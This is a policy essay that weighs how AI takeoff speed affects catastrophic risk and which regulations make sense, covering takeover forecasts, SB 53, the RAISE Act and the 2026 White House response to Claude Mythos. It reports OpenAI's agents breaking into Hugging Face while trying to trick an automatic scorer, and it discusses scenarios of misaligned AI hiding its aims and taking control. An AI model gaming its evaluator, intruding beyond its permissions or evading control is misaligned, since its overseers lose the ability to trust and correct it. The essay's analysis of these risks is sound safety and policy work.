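Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the current race continues. If governments adopt the plan, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. These are one forecaster's guesses, and he has spent years warning about AI. Still, the gap between them shows how much he thinks a slower takeoff would help. Even the 15% estimate assumes a slow takeoff with international inspections, public research and a long pause to work on safety.

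The group has run about 100 role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten of them, the United States and China had already informally agreed to try something like the plan, and these went much better on average. This is weak evidence, because the players invented much of what happened, including whether the AI was misaligned. But the games do suggest one way the plan could fail. In roughly two games, governments restricted computing power without finding out what companies were using it for. After several years with little progress on alignment, a new administration lifted the restrictions and misaligned AI took over.

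### Would people use the extra time?

Those games show how a society could slow AI down and gain very little. Greenblatt (2025), *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% with the most political will to 75% when hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to prevent it. The estimates differ mainly in how hard people try, which suggests that a slow takeoff could be very dangerous if governments and companies treated it as a reason to relax.

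The evidence in 2026 on whether people respond to warnings is mixed. Kokotajlo found the break-in at Hugging Face worse than anything he had expected to see so early. But he also thought governments were doing better than he had expected a year or two before, partly because the Trump administration had been willing to confront AI companies. There are also older successes, such as the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to limits on a new kind of genetic engineering until they knew more about its dangers. But they were a small group and didn't have trillions of dollars at stake.

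Warnings may also never come. An AI might treat people about as well as a considerate person treats insects, avoiding harm when that is easy. It wouldn't be hiding anything, but it would cause no trouble while it was weak. If such systems slowly spread and took over more land and energy, people might notice the problem only after decades, when they could no longer do much about it.

Small steps can also add up to a large risk. If developers release 20 increasingly capable models, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18%. To lower that chance, people have to learn enough from each model to make the next one safer.

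Meanwhile, as Christiano warned, people would find it harder and harder to stop relying on AI. A hospital that has used AI for a year can go back to its old procedures, but after fifteen years it may have nobody left who remembers them.

Dangerous AI also gets easier to build. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a system that needs a huge data centre today may eventually run on a university's computers. Alexander points out that two governments could then no longer enforce a deal by watching large data centres. For this reason, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan wanted to restrict what researchers can publish. Kokotajlo replied that this might slow progress, but would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

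Even supporters of a slowdown don't want AI to develop as slowly as possible, partly because agreements between rivals tend to break down. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years after it took effect. A country might also hide about 1.5% of the world's AI chips and use them to build a superintelligence in secret, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take somewhat more than a decade. During a slowdown, people would also still face the risk of nuclear war and pandemics, and would die of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured.

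A slowdown could even make a later takeoff faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under the plan, companies would hold back their software but keep building data centres. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

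The AI Futures Project anticipated this and wants each country to put its new data centres where the other can destroy them if the deal fails. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy them, because its rival would probably retaliate and both would lose much of their economies. This objection applies to one plan, and the Forethought writer broadly sympathises with that plan. But the objection also shows why several years of slow progress are not good evidence that progress will stay slow. Something may be holding AI back, and the longer the restraint lasts, the more sudden the change could be when it ends.

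### How much does the total risk fall?

A simple calculation shows how much it helps to learn that a fast takeoff is unlikely. Leaving out the possibility of a stall for now, the total risk is:

chance of a fast takeoff × chance of catastrophe if it is fast + chance of a slow takeoff × chance of catastrophe if it is slow

Suppose, for illustration, that a fast takeoff has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe then depends on how likely a fast takeoff is and how dangerous a slow one would be.

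| Chance of catastrophe in a slow takeoff | Total risk if a fast takeoff is 30% likely | Total risk if it is 10% likely | Total risk if it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 13% | 10% |
| 1% | about 13% | about 5% | 1% |
| 0% | 12% | 4% | 0% |

In the top row, good news about takeoff speed cuts the total risk from 19% to 13%, a worthwhile reduction of nearly a third. But 9 of the remaining 13 percentage points now come from slow takeoffs, so someone who wants to reduce the risk further should mostly worry about those.

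The middle row is much better for the slowdown argument, because the same news cuts the total by more than half, from about 13% to 5%. But a 5% chance of catastrophe is still high. To conclude that there is no serious risk, someone would have to show both that a fast takeoff is very unlikely and that the chance of catastrophe in a slow one is close to zero. Sacks's observations about close competition between models are relevant to the first claim but hardly relevant to the second.

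Including a stall changes this result only slightly. The opening section used a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, 50% of a slow one and 20% of a stall. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% in a slow takeoff and 1% in a stall, the total risk is about 17%. Ruling out a fast takeoff entirely lowers it to about 7%.

The risk of catastrophe in a slow takeoff would be hard to get close to zero, because several different things could go wrong. Five independent dangers with a 2% chance each give a total risk of nearly 10%. To bring the total down to 1%, each would have to be about ten times less likely. A sceptic with a convincing answer to AI takeover, for instance, still has to address engineered pandemics and coups.

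Nobody knows the real figures. Kokotajlo's 15% is for an unusually careful slow takeoff, so he presumably thinks an unregulated one would be worse. MacAskill's estimate of 1–10% isn't specific to a slow takeoff, and it leaves out disasters that humanity would survive. Both men work on AI risk. Someone like Cal Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, would presumably choose much lower numbers, but because he doubts AI will become so capable, which has little to do with the speed of takeoff.

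### Rapid change without a feedback loop

Some critics of the AI Futures Project's plan still used a form of the slowdown argument in July 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, paraphrases them as saying that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon and that there is no reason to slow down something "already slow enough on its own". MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most detailed reason to doubt this argument: AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade even without an intelligence explosion.

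Their argument starts from the amount of research that people and AI do. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power companies use to run AI models has been growing about 2.5-fold each year, and running a model of a given quality has become about ten times as efficient each year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers companies can run by about 25 each year. At first this barely affects the total amount of research, because AI contributes so little. Once AI does as much research as people, the total starts to grow at roughly the same rate as AI research.

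MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance of a *software feedback loop*, in which AI keeps improving its own software without needing more chips, but their conservative scenario leaves it out. They assume that AI matches human researchers only after companies have run out of electricity for bigger training runs, and that the other trends also slow. Efficiency then improves 2.5-fold each year and computing power doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade.

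Ten million times as much research effort would speed up technology by less than that, because discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, and researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. After allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for shortages of laboratories and equipment. Their conservative scenario still provides a thousand times that much.

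The weakest part of the argument is how it accounts for physical limits on research. Drug trials can't go much faster just because there are more researchers to analyse the results, and thinking can't replace experiments that nobody has done. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and rely more on simulations. They also say that progress could be very fast on average even if medicine stood still, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science made up for it. That may be true, but a century of progress in pure mathematics would force far fewer urgent decisions on governments than a century of progress in weapons. Their conclusion also depends on AI matching human researchers, which they think is fairly likely within two decades.

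If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a takeoff that lasts ten years counts as slow but would not feel slow. In their accelerated history, the first non-stop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. Scientists test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. People would still think, argue and hold elections at the usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advances normally but everybody is awake for an hour and 40 minutes a day. A law that took three years to pass, as the EU's AI Act did, would come into force after the equivalent of thirty years of technological change.

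Even the AI Futures Project's deliberate slowdown would be very fast by ordinary standards. In its scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37. The benefits of a slow takeoff therefore depend a great deal on how slow it is. Institutions would have a reasonable chance to adapt if it took forty years. If it took five, engineers might have time to fix some faults, but there would be only two or three congressional elections.

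### The main risks in each world

Takeoff speed doesn't affect every risk in the same way. A stall would be the safest of the three worlds for most of these risks, but society would still change. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, it would change society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. The table gives a rough judgement of each risk, assuming governments make no special effort to prevent it.

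| Risk | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes control | Highest, because people have little time to find and fix mistakes | Lower, but still serious if AI hides its aims or competition discourages caution | Low, if AI stops improving while it is too weak to take over |
| Biological attack | High for a short period, then depends on who controls the most advanced AI and how they use it | May rise for years, because vaccines and other defences take a long time to build | Continues at whatever level existing AI allows, and falls if governments build defences |
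| Cyberattack | High, because new methods of attack arrive faster than people can fix software | Frequent damage, but defenders have longer to prepare for each new ability | Continues as existing tools spread, then probably falls as software gets safer |
| People gradually lose influence | Other dangers probably come first | Highest, because AI has time to replace people throughout society | Limited, as long as much of the work still needs people |
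| A small group seizes power | Highest, because a lead of a few months could be decisive | Serious once AI can replace soldiers and officials | Low where rulers still need people's cooperation, though AI can already help with surveillance and propaganda |

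## Which policies still make sense without a fast takeoff?

The case for regulating AI does not seem to depend on a fast takeoff. Neither of the best-known state AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, defines catastrophic risk in terms of takeoff, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. Both address disasters that a single model could help cause, however quickly AI is improving.

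### What the law counts as catastrophic

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

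- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Only the last of these has much to do with an AI takeover, and a model could evade control without being superintelligent or improving itself. The thresholds are also far below the scale of the disasters people usually have in mind when they argue about AI. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which did not use AI, did about $10 billion of damage by the US government's estimate.

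New York's law is now nearly the same as California's. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaced this with California's definition almost word for word. Hochul signed it in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states make large developers publish and follow safety plans, but neither requires a company to get a model approved before releasing it.

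The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets no figure for deaths or damage. Of the three texts, it comes closest to mentioning takeoff, because it lists self-improvement as one of eight possible causes of loss of control. The code also treats a risk as more worrying if it could develop faster than people can respond, but speed is only a contributing factor, so a slow danger can qualify too.

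Three federal proposals would go further than the state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, though none had become law by early December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, the measure most obviously aimed at a fast takeoff. An earlier federal bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers loss of control, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety group Apollo Research note.

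### Measures that depend on speed

The main purpose of a pause or a limit on capability growth is to give people more time. If takeoff would otherwise last six months, a two-year pause gives them five times as long. If it would last twenty years, the same pause gives them only 10% longer, but still delays new medicines and other benefits by two years. The case for a long pause is therefore much weaker without a fast takeoff, though people might still need the extra time if alignment turned out to be very hard.

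Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely could reasonably support giving a government the power to impose a pause while opposing its use now. The power does little harm while unused, and a government would need to have it before a fast takeoff began. The SAFE AI Act would be slow even to create this power, since most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. The power could also be abused, and people who share Sacks's worry about censorship have good reason to want narrow, published conditions for using it.

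Incident reporting is more useful in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Annual summaries of reported incidents are due from January 2027 in California and from January 2028 in New York. If a takeoff lasted eight months, the next summary might come out after it had ended. Over ten years, lawmakers could read ten summaries and amend the rules several times. People who expect AI to improve gradually therefore have a better reason to support the two states' laws than people who expect a fast takeoff.

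The reporting rules would give little warning unless they covered small failures, and California's SB 53 may not. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was physically hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. SB 53 would require a report of such an incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and it had happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Since the agents had mostly been trying to trick the automatic scorer, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. The EU code looks better suited to such cases because its signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

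Testing models for misuse makes sense however fast AI advances, since the tests measure what an attacker could do with a model that already exists. Better vaccines, earlier detection of outbreaks and faster software repairs would be worth having even if AI progress stalled, because they also help against natural diseases and hackers who don't use AI. The case for protecting a model's weights from theft is more complicated, because if open-weight models catch up within months, secrecy only delays attackers by that long. The delay still gives defenders time to fix their software, but the most expensive protection, against a foreign spy agency, is easier to justify if a lead of a few months could be decisive.

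A slow takeoff also calls for some policies that these state laws leave out. The laws count only harm from a single incident, so they do not cover a gradual loss of human influence. They also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government", which could include the automated army in Davidson's example of a coup. Someone convinced that takeoff will be slow should want legislators to address these gaps, perhaps starting with limits on the domestic use of military AI.

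### Why slow adoption is not a case against regulation

The best-known case that AI will change the world slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject fast takeoff and expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

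Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. They expect the last two to stay slow where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One newer tool, which the company Epic built to predict sepsis, seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting sepsis before a doctor suspects it. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a crash is so much worse than a lost game.

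Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a better reason to expect gradual change than anything in Sacks's post. They think it would hold even if AI research sped up enormously, because they believe both the benefits and the risks come mainly from people using AI. A surprisingly good or disappointing model therefore wouldn't show whether they are right.

But Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation is one of the things that slow adoption, citing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which supervises medical devices in the United States, and the EU's AI Act. So a government that scrapped such rules because adoption was slow and safe would remove part of the reason it was slow and safe. They write that as AI enters new high-stakes areas, "we can and must regulate them". Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. It led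 to new limits on trading, including automatic halts.

For catastrophic risks, they prefer *resilience*, which means making society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. They argue that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, letting only a few licensed companies build advanced AI might prevent some misuse but would also give those companies a lot of power.

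The weakest part of the essay is its assumption that the risks come mainly from deployment. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. And a hospital's caution about buying new software doesn't slow down a criminal.

### How far apart are the two camps?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help make clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research right away, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Self-driving cars have needed decades of practice, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group thinks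 those decades reflect how inefficiently earlier AI learned rather than a permanent limit.

These surveys count anyone who uses AI, including people who don't rely on it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Still, if doctors and lawyers use chatbots without waiting for their employers to approve them, careful approval procedures protect people less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The AI Futures Project is most convincing about AI companies, since Anthropic already leaves about a quarter of its research and development to AI.

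The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to be automated gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect such a moment either, but it does expect much faster growth. It objects more strongly to the idea that people shouldn't prepare for speculative or not yet immediate dangers.

The gap narrowed further in November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They want to measure how close AI is to doing so, because they think most existing tests overstate this by using tasks whose answers are easy to check. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers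 clearly rejected the papers. This result is compatible with the figure from Anthropic, since an AI can complete many of the tasks in a research project without being able to run it. Both camps have reason to want regular, public measurements of this kind.

In a chart, Kapoor and colleagues sort people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the human and institutional obstacles that slow its effects. They think many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Defenders of existing institutions often make the opposite mistake of taking only the obstacles seriously. The essay uses drug development as an example. If clinical trials are what delays new medicines, people should ask how to make trials faster and better, instead of ignoring them or treating the delay as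 permanent.

They accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. The short lag between closed and open-weight models supports that expectation. Resilience is a good defence against cyberattacks, which societies can usually recover from, but a much weaker one against a permanent loss of control. Whether it should come first therefore depends partly on how likely one thinks such a loss is.

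### Could governments wait until harm appears?

Gradual progress makes it more attractive to wait until AI causes some harm and then pass a law aimed at that harm. Lawmakers would know what they were trying to prevent and would avoid burdening companies with rules against dangers that never arrive. New York halved the death threshold in its AI law before the law took effect, which suggests that such details are hard to get right in advance. The Flash Crash is a good precedent, because the market recovered quickly and regulators then fixed a specific weakness.

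Waiting to regulate works if the first harm is noticeable and survivable, and if the government can respond before something worse happens. The White House's change of course in 2026 is a useful test of the last condition.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that the administration was at first openly scornful of AI safety. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked the previous administration's order on safety testing. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That June, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

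In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated hacking tools without human help. The White House considered it a national security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Officials began discussing government reviews of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide early access to theirs. At the start of June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The reviews are voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

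A government that had mocked the idea of safety testing adopted a form of it within about two months, in response to what the model could do and before any disaster. This is evidence for waiting, and it counts against critics who assume that governments will only respond to mass death.

However, the quick response depended on what others had done earlier. Anthropic chose to restrict the model and disclose what it could do, while another company might have released it without saying much. The government could also give the reviews to the renamed institute because the previous administration had created it before any such emergency. If everyone had waited, the government might have had no disclosure to react to and nobody to do the reviews.

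The response was also incomplete. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not make it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By late September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with similar abilities. A voluntary American review does nothing about that model. Two months is very fast for a government, but it could control access for only about five months in total.

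Sriram Krishnan, who had said the previous August that the idea of imminent AGI had been disproved, ruled out going much further. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the Financial Times on 3 July, while preparing to leave the White House. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that he objected to companies needing "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". This is a reasonable worry about licensing, particularly for small companies, and it does not depend on takeoff speed.

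But only weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos and had paused the launch of a new OpenAI model. So the administration was already stopping some releases while promising never to create an agency to approve them. Companies may find this harder to plan for than a licence with published rules. It also gives officials more room to favour their friends or punish a model whose answers they dislike, which is close to the abuse that Sacks fears. The administration circulated a draft order for a body through which the leading AI companies would regulate themselves, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it stalled.

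If AI is improving gradually, a government can reasonably wait for better evidence before adopting licensing or a long pause, but delaying incident reports and tests makes little sense because they provide that evidence. They also take longer to set up than one might expect. New York's RAISE Act, which mainly requires companies to disclose information, will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it in June 2025.
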